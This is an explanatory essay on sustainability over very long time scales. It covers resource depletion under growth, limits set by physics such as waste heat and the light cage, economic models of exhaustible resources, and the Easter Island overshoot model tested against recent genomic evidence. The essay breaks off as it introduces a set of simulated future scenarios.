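# Sustainability over trillions of years: resource use, irreversible collapse and the limits set by physics

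## What sustainability means, and for how long

Sustainability is the ability of something to keep going, over a stated period, at or above a stated level. Most people meet the word in discussions of the environment, where it describes a forest, a fishery or a national economy over a few decades. Philosophers and futurists also study very long-term sustainability, which means keeping something, usually civilization itself, going for millions to trillions of years, past the time when Earth can support life. They ask whether a civilization, perhaps one that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has changed for the better, could go on producing what is valuable for as long as physics allows, or whether it would use up the resources it depends on and collapse. The answer depends partly on economics and physics, but also a good deal on how one defines sustainability.

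The word comes from forestry. In 1713 Hans Carl von Carlowitz, who ran the mining administration of Saxony, published *Sylvicultura oeconomica*, a treatise on growing trees. Saxony's smelting furnaces burned charcoal and nearby forests were running out, so he proposed that foresters cut only as much wood as planned replanting could replace. Schmithüsen (2013), in *Three hundred years of applied sustainability in forestry*, credits him with the first documented use of the German *Nachhaltigkeit*, but Warde (2011), in *The Invention of Sustainability*, finds the term in the 1650s. The idea is older than the term, since a French ordinance of 1346 required owners to sell timber in a way that let their forests sustain themselves for ever. By 1795 the forester Georg Ludwig Hartig had extended the rule into a duty to ensure that descendants benefited from the forests at least as much as the living.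 The wide modern sense dates from 1987, when a United Nations commission led by the Norwegian politician Gro Harlem Brundtland published *Our Common Future*, known as the Brundtland Report. It defined sustainable development as development that "meets the needs of the present without compromising the ability ...".

The definition has been very influential, but it leaves nearly everything open, including how many future generations count and whose needs matter. Sustainability is not in itself a term of praise, since a sprinter's pace is unsustainable without being bad. Owe and Baum (2021) argue in *The Ethics of Sustainability for Artificial Intelligence* that people who treat sustainability as a goal have to say what should be able to continue and why, for how long, and how much effort it deserves.

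Owe and Baum explain the "why" with a chain. Sunlight is valuable because people can turn it into electricity, electricity because it can power AI systems, and AI systems because they can help people have enjoyable lives. The chain ends there because enjoyable lives are good in themselves. Moral philosophers call this intrinsic value, and they say that everything earlier in the chain has instrumental value, meaning value as a means to something else. The distinction matters for sustainability because means can be replaced. Someone who wants a forest only for its timber loses nothing if another material works as well, but someone who values the forest for its own sake cannot accept a substitute. Owe and Baum point out that certain species could die out with little effect on human welfare, so the case for protecting them rests mainly on the view that they matter for their own sake.

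Writers on sustainability rarely say how long they have in mind. Owe and Baum reviewed 82 publications on AI and sustainability and found that 74 gave no time scale, while seven of the other eight said only "future generations". None said how much effort sustainability was worth. That question involves trade-offs between people living now and people living later, which economists often handle with a discount rate, the percentage by which they reduce the value of a future benefit for each year of delay. It also involves an old dispute about how much morality can demand of anyone.

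Owe and Baum hold that a person's worth does not depend on when they live, so someone alive in the year 22021 counts for as much as someone alive in 2021. Since the future could be immensely long, they conclude that it deserves a major share of present effort. They admit that a reader who rejects equality across time can reject this conclusion. They also treat sustainability as a minimum standard, separate from making the future as good as it can be, because a society that lived forever at bare subsistence would satisfy the Brundtland definition.

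### Stocks, flows and substitutes

Whatever a civilization wants to sustain, it must draw on stocks or flows of resources. A stock is a fixed amount that use reduces, such as the oil in a field. A flow, such as sunlight, arrives at a rate that use today need not reduce. In a forest, the standing timber is a stock and the yearly growth is a flow. The flow depends on the stock, since a clear-felled hillside grows no timber.

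Brundtland's commission applied different rules to renewable and non-renewable resources. Forests and fish stocks need not shrink if people take no more than natural growth replaces. Any use of fossil fuels and minerals reduces what is left. The commission allowed their use but asked that it be slow enough for acceptable substitutes to arrive before the resource runs out.

The main dispute in the economics of sustainability is how far things people make can replace what nature provides. Economists use "capital" for anything that yields benefits over time. They distinguish made capital (machines, buildings and, on a broad definition, skills and knowledge) from natural capital (minerals, forests, a stable climate). Under weak sustainability, made capital may replace natural capital, and each generation meets its obligation if it passes on capital worth at least as much in total as it received.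 Strong sustainability requires that some natural capital be preserved (the ozone layer is the usual example) because nothing people make can replace it.

Norway shows how well weak sustainability can work. It has pumped out a great deal of oil and put the surplus into a fund worth more than a trillion dollars, from which later generations can draw an income. The Pacific island of Nauru tried something similar with phosphate. A century of mining left about 80% of the island uninhabitable, and the trust fund meant to replace the phosphate, by some estimates as much as a billion dollars, then lost almost everything. Nauru failed the test of weak sustainability, since its total capital fell, but its accounts could have looked healthy until the money was lost, when it was too late to put the phosphate back. Made capital can vanish much faster than it accumulates, and this risk matters far more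 over ten thousand generations than over one.

### One forest at three time scales

Suppose a forest holds 100,000 cubic metres of timber and grows by a steady 2% a year, though real forests are less regular. If foresters cut 2,000 cubic metres a year, the standing timber stays constant. If they cut 3,000, the loss grows each year because a smaller forest adds less timber. About 15,000 cubic metres remain after 50 years, and foresters cut the last of it in the fifty-sixth year.

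Carlowitz's rule passes the test of sustainability over 50 years. The heavier cut also passes if the only test is whether the forest still yields 3,000 cubic metres a year, but it fails if the test includes the state of the forest. A definition of sustainability therefore needs to state a level as well as a period, and a short period can make a ruinous practice look sound until very near the end.

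Over 10,000 years, even the forest's growth rate becomes uncertain. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) reports that over the past million years warm periods have come roughly every 100,000 years and lasted about 15,000, and that the present one began about 10,000 years ago. On that pattern alone, the cold would return well within the next 10,000 years. Climate models suggest that greenhouse gas emissions will extend the present warm period by somewhere between 30,000 and 500,000 years, but in a climate quite unlike the one in which the forest grew up. Cutting no more than grows would still be good advice, but it could not guarantee that anything grows. Whether the forestry is sustainable then depends on what the foresters meant to sustain. This wood on this hillside has poor prospects, but a supply of timber might last if people keep planting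 wherever trees will grow. The Brundtland commission accepted that kind of substitution, at least within a single watershed.

Every rule for sustainability fails at a billion years, because by roughly then the brightening Sun will have made Earth uninhabitable. Untouched forests and perfectly managed ones will both die. Strong sustainability, if it means keeping natural capital where it is, therefore cannot continue beyond that point. Anything meant to last longer must be something that can be moved off Earth, such as seeds, knowledge or people, and someone must be able to move it.

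### Long horizons, opposite conclusions

Tonn (2007), in *Futures sustainability*, argues that sustainability should mean keeping life on Earth going until it has settled at least one home outside the solar system. Probes would have to visit candidate planets before any settlers set out. At plausible speeds and distances, that search could take from several thousand to hundreds of thousands of years, and settlement could take thousands more. He therefore proposes that sustainability extend at least tens of thousands of years into the future. The search may turn out shorter than he feared, although the distances have not changed. In 2007 no known planet around another star looked remotely habitable, but Baum and colleagues cite a later estimate that 22% of Sun-like stars have Earth-like planets.

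Tonn wants three things to survive into the distant future: life from Earth, humans (along with any species that succeeds them, natural or engineered), and the potential to escape the planet's end. He compares preserving that potential to the old advice against eating one's seed corn. An Earth could be rich in species and home to a few people living in bliss, yet have no concentrated fuel left because their ancestors burned it all. Such a world would succeed by most environmental standards but fail by Tonn's, because nothing on it would outlive the planet.

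Tonn uses three probabilities to explain why humans belong on his list despite what they do to other species. Let *p* be the chance that humans avoid extinction and get life off the planet, *q* the chance that a new intelligent species would evolve if humans died out, and *r* the chance that the new species would then succeed. Human extinction would serve life on Earth better only if *q* × *r* were greater than *p*. If the new species would do about as well as humans, *r* equals *p*, and *q* × *r* must be smaller than *p* because *q* is less than 1. With invented figures of 10% for *p* and 20% for *q*, the new species would need a better than 50% chance of success, compared with 10% for humans. The argument depends heavily on *r* being close to *p*, and Tonn's only reason for assuming this is that a new species could as easily be worse than humans as better. Someone who thinks humans are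 unusually destructive will reject that assumption, but they also need *q* to be fairly high, and Tonn doubts that intelligence would evolve again in the time left.

His most urgent claim is that present technological society, which lives on fuels and materials that will run short, has about 1,000 years to build a society that can last. He gives no calculation for this figure, so it is best read as a planning horizon long enough for slow losses to show. For example, a country might have enough oil for the next ten years but none left after a thousand.

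Tom Murphy agrees that modern society cannot last, but draws nearly the opposite lesson. In *Sustainable Timescales*, an undated essay on the blog Do the Math, he calls a practice sustainable if the changes it brings are gradual enough for ecosystems to adapt. Civilization is 5,000 to 10,000 years old, so he says anyone who hopes it is still in its infancy should first ask whether a practice could continue for another 10,000 years. If it could, his second test is whether it could continue for hundreds of thousands or even millions of years, the time other species need to evolve alongside it. Murphy thinks modern industrial life fails both tests, because it uses up irreplaceable resources within centuries and has driven extinction rates to roughly 1,000 times their normal level. He hopes that at least some people will return to a humbler place among other species.

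The extinction figures are good evidence that the present pace of change does harm, but weaker evidence that no technological civilization could ever go slowly enough. Murphy asserts the second claim on the ground that modernity needs too many resources to be spread over a longer period. He and Tonn differ mostly in their aims, however. A modest human population that lived within its ecosystem for ten million years would fully satisfy Murphy, but Tonn would see an Earth that had used up the resources it needed for its future.

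### Four kinds of future

Tonn's blissful and doomed Earth is an example of what philosophers call an existential catastrophe, an event that ends humanity or permanently and drastically reduces what it could achieve. By this definition, an existential catastrophe need not kill anyone, and people may live contentedly after one.

To compare such futures Baum and colleagues speak of long-term trajectories, the paths that civilization could take over the whole time it might exist. They count as human any civilization that descends from the present population, even if its members are a new species or machines. They then sort the paths into four classes:

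- On a status quo trajectory, civilization stays broadly recognizable into the distant future.
- On a catastrophe trajectory, one or more events do it serious harm, which may mean extinction or may mean survivors without industry, or without agriculture either.
- On a technological transformation trajectory, a radical breakthrough (their candidates are atomically precise manufacturing, biotechnology and AI) puts civilization on a fundamentally different course, for better or worse.
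- On an astronomical trajectory, civilization spreads beyond Earth and keeps itself going there.

The classes overlap, since a breakthrough in AI could lead to disaster or to expansion into space. They also do not correspond exactly to existential catastrophe. A war that destroys industry puts civilization on a catastrophe trajectory, but the loss is existential only if the survivors never regain civilization's earlier potential. A technological transformation could be existential without a visible crash if a small group used the new powers to enslave everyone else permanently.

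Baum and colleagues think the status quo is the hardest of these to maintain, though they acknowledge that they may be underestimating its durability. Agriculture and industry have each transformed civilization already, mass extinctions have recurred throughout the history of life, and a civilization that escaped every other upheaval would still eventually lose its planet. Whether the status quo is worth sustaining depends on what has intrinsic value. People slaughtered about 68 billion animals for food in 2012, a substantial fraction of them after lives of suffering on factory farms. If that suffering counts, they note, the total value of the world today might be negative, in which case sustaining it unchanged for a million years would be harmful.

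## Living on a finite stock

Even a civilization worth sustaining could run out of supplies, since much of what people use today comes from stocks that nothing refills. The size of a stock matters less than whether its use rises, stays level or falls, and whether people can substitute something else for it.

### How growth uses up a stock

At constant use the sum is a single division: a stock *S*, used at *c* a year, lasts *S*/*c* years. Suppose instead that use starts at *c* and grows at a steady rate *g*. After *t* years people are using *c* exp(*gt*) a year, where exp is the exponential function, and their total use so far is *c*(exp(*gt*) − 1)/*g*. The stock runs out in the year *T* when that total equals *S*. Solving for *T* gives

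*T* = ln(1 + *gS*/*c*) / *g*

where ln is the natural logarithm. The physicist Albert Bartlett, in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*, used this calculation to show how quickly growing demand empties a mine or an oil field. A book review from the American Physical Society gives his name for *T*, the exponential expiration time.

A supply that would last a trillion years at constant use, some seventy times the present age of the universe, would last only about 2,300 years if use grew by 1% a year. In this case *gS*/*c* is ten billion, and its logarithm is about 23. A stock a billion times larger would last only about 2,070 years longer. At 1% growth, use doubles every 69 years, and slightly more is used in each doubling period than in all the earlier ones together. Doubling the stock therefore adds only about 69 years, however large the stock was.

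Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, apply the same formula to the largest fuel supply on Earth, the deuterium in seawater. Deuterium is a heavy form of hydrogen that could fuel commercial fusion reactors, if engineers learn to build them. They estimate that the deuterium holds more than twenty million times the energy of all remaining coal, oil, gas and uranium. The table below uses their figures for the two fuel supplies, with world energy use starting at its present level.

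| Supply | Constant use | 1% growth | 3% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal, oil, gas and uranium | 1,000 years | 240 years | 115 years |
| Deuterium in seawater | 25 billion years | 1,930 years | 680 years |
| A trillion-year supply | 1 trillion years | 2,300 years | 800 years |
| A billion times more than that | 10²¹ years | 4,370 years | 1,500 years |

Nachtrieb and Smith worry about AI because its electricity demand has recently grown by about 15% a year. If all energy use grew that fast, the deuterium would run out in about 150 years. But AI used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and a small sector can grow for a while at a rate that a whole economy cannot match. They expect higher electricity prices and more efficient hardware to slow AI's growth. The case against endless growth holds even at 1% a year.

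Switching from stocks to flows does not let growth continue indefinitely either, because growing demand soon reaches the rate at which a flow arrives. Dutil and Dumas (2007), in *Sustainability*, calculate that at 2% annual growth humanity would need all the sunlight falling on Earth in 466 years, the Sun's entire output in 1,533 and the output of the whole Milky Way in 2,729. If power use took a million years to rise from today's level to the galaxy's output, it would grow by an average of only about 0.005% a year. Any civilization that lasts that long must therefore keep its energy use nearly constant for almost all of its history.

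### The light cage

Colin McInnes showed in 2002 that people could not settle other star systems fast enough to keep growing, even if they travelled at the speed of light. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) explains his argument using a population that grows by 1% a year and keeps its density constant by spreading outwards in a sphere. The population needs 1% more volume each year, and because volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, the radius must grow by a third of 1%. At a radius of 300 light-years, that is one light-year every year, so the edge has to move at the speed of light. McInnes called this sphere the light cage. A population that starts from a sphere the size of Earth reaches it in about 8,000 years. After that it becomes crowded again, and McInnes expected it to collapse unless growth slowed.

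The figure of 8,000 years is generous because it assumes people could fill the space between the stars as densely as they fill a ball the size of Earth. Nachtrieb and Smith instead count the starlight within reach, and get the same radius for 1% growth after only about 4,400 years. Slower ships make the cage much smaller but don't change the date much. Wiley thinks 5% of light speed is a more realistic pace for the frontier, allowing for stops to build new ships. At that pace the cage has a radius of 15 light-years, contains 52 stars, and fills after about 7,000 years. At 1% of light speed the radius would be 3 light-years, and no star other than the Sun is that close. Slower population growth makes the cage larger. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2018) uses current growth rates of 0.87% to 1.23% and puts the limit at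 roughly 230 to 330 light-years.

Wiley accepts the geometry but doubts that collapse would follow, because a population can level off, and Earth's seems likely to do so long before anyone leaves for another star. He also doubts that one overcrowded system could swamp its neighbours, since few people could travel between star systems in any given year. For the same reason, emigration would do little for the people who stayed behind. Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, object to a wider class of sustainability arguments, which they think commit a "monocultural fallacy" by treating a whole species as if it had one culture. Some colonies might grow until they crashed while others did not.

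McInnes himself described a civilization that would avoid the light cage, because its older settlements would keep their populations steady and only those at the frontier would grow. It could fill the galaxy in a few million years, but its growth would not be exponential. If it expands at a constant speed, the settled volume grows with the cube of time, so after 10,000 years it is growing by about 0.03% a year. The light cage is therefore a firm limit on growth, but only weak evidence that a spreading civilization would collapse.

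### Eating the cake slowly

If use stops growing, the stock again lasts *S*/*c* years, which may be a very long time. To make it last for ever, use has to keep falling. Economists call the choice of how fast to use up a stock that can't be replaced the cake-eating problem. One way to avoid ever exhausting the stock is to use a fixed fraction of what remains each year. If people use 1% a year, about 37% is left after a century, but the amount they use each year also shrinks towards zero.

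The 1% rule eventually fails a civilization that needs a fixed minimum each year. Suppose the stock holds a trillion units and civilization needs at least one unit a year. Under the rule, people use ten billion units in the first year and drop below one unit after about 2,300 years, with about a hundred units left. Had they used one unit a year from the start, they could have lasted a trillion years, the longest possible because every year needs at least one unit. In general, a civilization with a minimum yearly need *m* can live on a stock *S* for at most *S*/*m* years. It could escape this limit only if its need kept shrinking fast enough. The fixed-fraction rule could forever meet a need that fell by 1% a year, if physics allowed the need to fall that far.

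Discounting is one reason planners might choose to use a trillion-year supply within a few thousand years. Suppose they measure each year's benefit, or utility, by the logarithm of consumption, so that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount, and discount future benefits at a yearly rate *r*. In the best plan, moving a unit of consumption from one year to another can't increase the total discounted benefit, so the last unit consumed must have the same discounted benefit in every year. With logarithmic utility, that benefit is exp(−*rt*) divided by consumption, which stays constant only if consumption also falls at the rate *r*. The best plan is therefore the fixed-fraction rule, with the discount rate as the fraction.

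With logarithmic utility and a discount rate of 1%, the best plan leaves about 0.005% of the stock after 1,000 years, and people alive then consume about 0.005% of what the first generation did. If the benefit of an extra unit fell by 2% for each 1% rise in consumption, the best plan at the same discount rate would leave about 0.7%. With logarithmic utility and a discount rate of 0.1%, it would leave 37%. With no discounting and an endless future, there is no best plan. An equal division among infinitely many years would give each year nothing, and planners could improve on any other division by spreading the stock more evenly.

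None of these plans allows for a minimum need, because logarithmic utility assigns a finite value to any consumption above zero. Whether or not discounting is morally justified, applying a rate that looks modest over a decade to a finite stock means using nearly all of it within a millennium.

### Replacing the resource with capital

In the cake-eating problem, the finite resource is all there is to consume. A real economy also has man-made capital, which can replace some of a resource, as insulation reduces the need for heating oil. In *Intergenerational Equity and Exhaustible Resources* (1974), the economist Robert Solow asked whether such an economy could hold consumption constant for ever on a finite stock. He assumed a fixed population, no technical progress and capital that never wears out. He also used the standard Cobb-Douglas formula, in which output is proportional to *K*^*a* ×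 *R*^*b*. *K* is capital, *R* is the amount of the resource used each year, and the exponents *a* and *b* measure how much each contributes. Under this formula, enough extra capital can always make up for using less of the resource. Solow found that constant consumption is possible if *a* is larger than *b*.

John Hartwick proposed a rule for saving in *Intergenerational Equity and the Investing of Rents from Exhaustible Resources* (1977). The rent on a resource is its sale price minus the cost of extracting it. If a society invests all of its rents in new capital and consumes the rest of its output, consumption stays constant. Norway's oil fund follows roughly the same idea.

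As an example with invented figures, suppose that *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.1, that extraction costs nothing, and that capital starts out worth three years of output. Rents are then 10% of output. By investing them, the society doubles its capital in 30 years and triples it in 60. To keep output steady, it needs only an eighth of the original resource flow after 30 years and a twenty-seventh after 60. Total resource use over all future time equals fifteen years of use at the original rate, so a stock that would last fifteen years at constant use can, on these assumptions, support constant consumption for ever.

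Whether consumption can be sustained depends heavily on the assumptions. If there is a ceiling on how much anyone can produce from a unit of the resource, then a finite stock yields a finite total output, and consumption must eventually fall towards zero. The same happens under Cobb-Douglas if *a* is not larger than *b*. Wear and tear is just as serious a problem. If capital loses 5% of its value a year, then once it is worth twenty years of output, replacing what wears out would take all of that output and leave nothing to consume. Population growth makes consumption per person even harder to sustain, although technical progress could offset some of these problems. Hartwick's rule also depends on prices that reflect true scarcity. If today's market prices are too low, a country could invest all its resource rent and still save too little.

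The Romanian-born economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen raised a more basic objection in *The Entropy Law and the Economic Process* (1971). He argued that all production turns concentrated energy and ordered matter into heat and waste, and that people need resources both to make machines and to run them. His former student Herman Daly took up the argument in a 1997 article, *Georgescu-Roegen versus Solow/Stiglitz*, which criticised both Solow and Joseph Stiglitz, who had built similar models in the 1970s. Daly argued that capital and labour transform materials, so they mostly complement resources and cannot replace them. He compared the Cobb-Douglas economy to a recipe that needs a cook and a kitchen but no flour.

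The example above illustrates his complaint. After a trillion years, capital would have grown about 33 billion times, and yearly use of the resource would have fallen by a factor of more than 10³¹. An economy that began by using a million tonnes of copper a year would by then use a few hundred atoms a year.

Solow and Stiglitz replied in the same issue of the journal. Solow granted that everything is subject to the entropy law, but thought it had no immediate practical importance for modelling a brief moment in a small corner of the universe. Stiglitz said the models were meant for questions about the next 50 or 60 years. He added that economists write them as if they ran to infinity, but that nobody takes those limits seriously.

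This is a fair defence of using the models for policy. But it gives up the words "for ever", which make the theorem interesting to anyone thinking about millions of years. On that scale Daly's argument is stronger, at least for an economy that lives on stocks alone. His objection does not settle what happens on a planet where sunlight keeps arriving and copper is not destroyed by use. There, capital only has to help a flow replace a stock.

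### Matter and power on a closed planet

*The Physics of Sustainability* (Halloy, Chatzimpiros and colleagues, 2025) examines how hard that handover would be. Earth exchanges energy with space but almost no matter. Sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere at about 10¹⁷ watts, while all the world's machines run on about 10¹³ watts, some 80% of it from fossil fuels. Energy is not scarce in total, but sunlight is spread so thin that matching one large fossil-fuel power station takes between 10 and 100 square kilometres of solar panels. The panels, wires and batteries also need metals, which come from finite stocks.

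Recycling could in principle turn a stock of metal into something like a flow, but current rates are far too low. Halloy and colleagues give recycling rates in the European Union of 24% for metals and 12% for materials overall. If 24% of a metal were recycled after every use, each tonne would be used only about 1.3 times on average. At 99%, it would be used 100 times, so a metal that spent fifty years in each product would provide about 5,000 years of service. To get a million years of service from the same metal, people could lose no more than 0.005% of it after each use.

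Modern products make such rates hard to reach. A single steel alloy can contain up to 20 elements, many of them in traces, and electronic-grade silicon must have less than one part per billion of impurities. Replacing lost metal takes more work as ores get poorer, since a kilogram of copper from 1% ore requires digging and crushing 100 kilograms of rock. Phosphorus is especially worrying because crops cannot grow without it. It has no significant gaseous form, so the air does not return it to fields as it does nitrogen, and farmers replace it from finite deposits of phosphate rock.

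Halloy and colleagues conclude that a lasting economy must use much less material and power than today's. It should run on renewable flows, rely mainly on the common elements that living things are made of, and use metals sparingly. They call the transition degrowth, meaning a deliberate reduction in physical quantities, not in money. They give strong evidence against endless growth in material use but much weaker evidence for how far use must fall, and they admit that nobody yet knows the range of sustainable steady states. They say that the second law of thermodynamics rules out perfect recycling, but they note that energy from outside can reverse the dispersal of materials, and sunlight supplies about ten thousand times the power that machines now use. How much of that power people can use to gather scattered atoms depends partly on engineering, and the recycling rates of 2025 are a poor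 guide to what recycling could achieve in a thousand years.

### Too much heat

Plentiful energy would cause a different problem, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, ask how long a planet could stay habitable if energy use kept growing and fuel never ran out. A planet's temperature settles where the heat it radiates equals the heat it receives, and radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature. Fusion, fission and fossil fuels release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel, so the planet warms until it radiates the extra heat.

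Human energy use now adds only about 0.04 watts of heat per square metre of Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 watts from the greenhouse gases people have added. Balbi and Lingam identify two dangerous levels of warming. At roughly 6°C, some ecological models predict a general collapse of biodiversity. At roughly 42°C, water vapour would reach so high in the atmosphere that the planet could begin to lose its oceans. In their model, if energy use grew by 1% a year from today's level, warming would reach 6°C after about 620 years and 42°C after about 840. Growth of 2% a year, close to the average since industrialization began, would halve both times.

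Other estimates are of the same order of magnitude. Wright and colleagues note that humanity's energy supply has doubled in 30 years and that, at this pace, in about 400 years it would equal all the sunlight striking Earth. If none of that energy came from the Sun, Earth would warm by about 50°C. Dutil and Dumas expect the first crisis within a century at 2% growth, because they set the limit at one watt per square metre. However, they seem to have counted only the disc that Earth presents to the Sun. Over the whole surface, energy use would take about 170 years to reach the same limit.

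Cutting waste heat to a tenth through better machines would only delay the problem, by about 230 years at 1% growth. Solar power adds less heat than other sources, since sunlight warms the planet whether or not anyone uses it. But dark panels absorb light that the ground would have reflected, and Balbi and Lingam estimate that this could add heat equal to up to 30% of the power collected. Solar power collected on Earth's surface is also limited by the sunlight that arrives there, and collecting more in space and beaming it down would heat the planet further.

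The simple model treats Earth as a single point with one average temperature and leaves out changes in clouds and in the composition of the atmosphere. Balbi and Lingam argue that these details would change the dates little, because under exponential growth even a large error in the heat makes only a modest difference to the timing. They also discuss, but do not model, how people could shade the planet with mirrors in space or particles in the upper atmosphere.

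A civilization that did none of this would have to keep its energy use constant or move part of it off the planet. Factories in orbit could shed their heat directly into space. Moving to another planet would take far longer. Balbi and Lingam cite estimates of up to 100,000 years to make one habitable with present abilities. At 1% annual growth in energy use, Earth would reach the heat limit in about 1,000 years, so growth here would have to stop long before another planet was ready.

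## Overuse and collapse

A forest or a fishery renews itself, unlike a mine, but it can still fail if the people who depend on it multiply faster than it grows back. They may not feel the shortage until there are far too many of them. Overshoot is growth beyond what a resource can keep supplying. Easter Island, or Rapa Nui, a small and very remote Pacific island, has long been the main example in writing on collapse. Its Polynesian settlers found it covered in palms, and they and their descendants carved giant stone statues there. When Dutch ships arrived in 1722, the palms were gone and perhaps 3,000 people lived on the island, apparently too few and too poor to have moved the largest statues.

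### Two equations for an island

Brander and Taylor (1998), in *The Simple Economics of Easter Island*, showed how a society could arrive at this state without war, drought or bad luck. They treat forest and soil as a single resource with a stock *S*, and let *L* be the number of people. Over time *t* the two change as follows:

d*S*/d*t* = *rS*(1 − *S*/*K*) − *αβLS*

d*L*/d*t* = *L*(*φαβS* − *m*)

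The resource equation is natural growth minus the harvest. A small stock grows at rate *r*, and growth falls to zero as the stock approaches *K*, the most the island can hold. In the harvest term, *β* is the share of working time spent harvesting and *α* measures how productive that work is. Each worker brings in less as the forest thins, but because nobody owns the forest, people have no reason to limit their harvest. In the population equation, *m* is the rate at which the population would shrink if the resource vanished, and *φ* measures how strongly a bigger harvest per person raises births or reduces deaths.

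Brander and Taylor count time in decades and start with 40 settlers and a full forest stock of 12,000 units. They set *α* at 0.00001, *β* at 0.4, *φ* at 4, *m* at 0.1 and *r* at 0.04. The population overshoots because it grows by about 9% a decade while the forest is intact, whereas the forest can never grow by more than 4% a decade. The population keeps rising until the stock has fallen to 6,250 units, about 900 years after the settlers land. By then about 10,000 people are harvesting 250 units a decade, while the forest regrows by only 120. The population then starts to fall, but the stock keeps shrinking for roughly another 250 years because people still harvest more than regrows.

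The system comes to rest only when births balance deaths and regrowth balances the harvest. Setting both equations to zero gives the steady state:

*S* = *m*/(*φαβ*) = 6,250

*L* = (*r*/*αβ*)(1 − *S*/*K*) ≈ 4,790

The island can therefore support about 4,790 people indefinitely, slightly less than half the number at the peak, and the population approaches that level through smaller and smaller swings. People die out only if *K* is below 6,250 units, because then even a full stock could not feed them well enough for births to match deaths. Brander and Taylor suggest that this happened on some of the dozen Polynesian islands that people had settled and abandoned before Europeans came. Nearly all of those dozen islands had few resources.

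Neither *r* nor *K* appears in the formula for the long-run stock. If the forest grows faster, the island ends up with more people but the same amount of forest, and each person eats the same amount as before. Better tools can even do harm, because doubling *α* halves the long-run stock and cuts the population the island can support to about 3,700.

Polynesians cleared forests on most of the islands they reached, so a good explanation also has to account for why Easter Island fared worse than the others. Brander and Taylor point to its slow-growing palm, which takes 40 to 60 years to bear fruit, while the common palms elsewhere in Polynesia take seven to ten. When they raise *r* from 0.04 to 0.35 to represent the faster palms, the population peaks at 42,245 and settles at 41,927, a drop too small for archaeologists to detect. Slow palms would also have made the damage hard to notice and repair.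 They estimate that the forest shrank by no more than 5% in a typical lifetime of about 30 years, and almost nobody who planted a palm would have lived to benefit from it.

### What the genomes show

The model gives a population of about 3,800 in 1722 and 3,400 in 1774, while visitors in those years estimated 3,000 and 2,000. The match is fair, but Brander and Taylor chose their numbers with the island's history in mind, and they call their conversion of palm ages into growth rates "plausible but very rough". The match shows that overuse could have produced such a history, though later evidence suggests that it did not.

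One problem with Brander and Taylor's model is its settlement date of about 400 AD, which follows the archaeology of the 1990s. *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* (Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues, 2024) puts the arrival of the first settlers at about 1250. The model takes 900 years to reach its population peak, so starting it in 1250 moves the peak to about 2150. If nothing else changes, the model gives a population of about 2,600 in 1722, still rising. That is close to what the Dutch found, and it requires no collapse. But the model also leaves more than 90% of the forest and soil in 1722, when the real palms had gone, so something must have destroyed them much faster than the model allows. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues mention a proposal that rats, which came with the settlers, contributed to the loss along with people.

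Moreno-Mayar and colleagues rely mainly on genetic evidence. They sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders whose remains reached a Paris museum in the 1870s and 1930s. These people were probably born before the 1860s, when Peruvian slave raiders and then smallpox reduced the island's population to about 110. A severe crash leaves traces in the DNA of later generations, because everyone descends from a few survivors. The researchers estimated population changes over 100 generations from patterns in how genetic variants occur together. They found a low point about 28 generations before the 15 islanders were born, at roughly the time of settlement, and steady growth after it.

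They then simulated genomes under many possible histories, some of which included a second crash in the 1600s, the usual date for the supposed collapse. The best fit to the real genomes had no such crash, and histories in which only 10% to 50% of the population survived it did not fit. In Brander and Taylor's model, the population falls from about 10,000 to 3,800, leaving 38%, which is within that range. The comparison is imperfect because the model's decline spreads over several centuries, while the simulated crashes happen at a set date. The model's early growth of up to 0.9% a year does not fit either, because the genomes fit best with growth below 0.3%.

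Genomes reveal a population's effective size, which depends on how many people had children and how much their numbers of children varied, not the actual number of people. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues therefore interpret only its rises and falls. Rapa Nui could still have lost less than half its population. The genomes also carry no information about the forest, and nobody disputes that people changed the island drastically. But it now looks doubtful that this damage caused a population collapse before Europeans arrived.

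### The model without its island

The equations still imply that if a resource regrows slowly and is open to all, and if people multiply when they eat well, the population will overshoot. With Easter Island in doubt, the evidence that this has happened must come from other examples. Brander and Taylor offer several, of uneven quality.

Ancient Mesopotamia, in what is now Iraq, is one of the better examples of overuse leading to collapse. Irrigation raised harvests for a while but also brought up salty groundwater. In the city-state of Ur, yields per unit of land fell by about half in the three centuries before 2000 BC. By about 1200 AD the occupied area of the region had shrunk to 5% or 6% of its peak. Rainfall fluctuated but showed no long-term trend, so farming practices probably did most of the damage. Among the Maya of Central America, whose population fell sharply after about 830, drought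 and soil erosion both contributed, and it is hard to tell how much of the drying people caused. The Chaco Anasazi of the southwestern United States abandoned much of their land after a drought began in 1134. They had survived equally severe droughts in the previous century, which suggests that a larger population had used up its margin of safety, although this is an inference from timing.

The cod fishery off Newfoundland is the clearest example of overuse. It closed in 1992 after stocks had fallen to less than 5% of their 1960 level, even though Canada was a rich country with fisheries scientists and a working government. Canada itself did not collapse, because Canadians had other food and other work. The fishery therefore supports the half of the model that describes the resource but does not test the rest.

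That other half fits modern societies badly. In rich countries births tend to fall as incomes rise, and Brander and Taylor expect that a society that became rich enough could escape the cycle. They also leave out technological progress and assume that nobody makes rules about who may harvest. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that some communities do make such rules, while others go on destroying the resource they share. Brander and Taylor accept that such differences could explain why Polynesian islands fared differently, without reference to palms. In *Economics and the Easter Island Metaphor*, Dalton, Coats and Taylor describe how later resource economists wanted to add conflict, institutions and changing technology to Brander and Taylor's model. Each addition makes the model more realistic, but also makes its outcome depend more on people's decisions and less on the growth rate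 of trees.

### Ten simulated futures

*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) models collapse on a planetary scale. It runs 200 simulations of 1,000 years for each of ten imagined human futures, which range from a surveillance state to a society of abundance.

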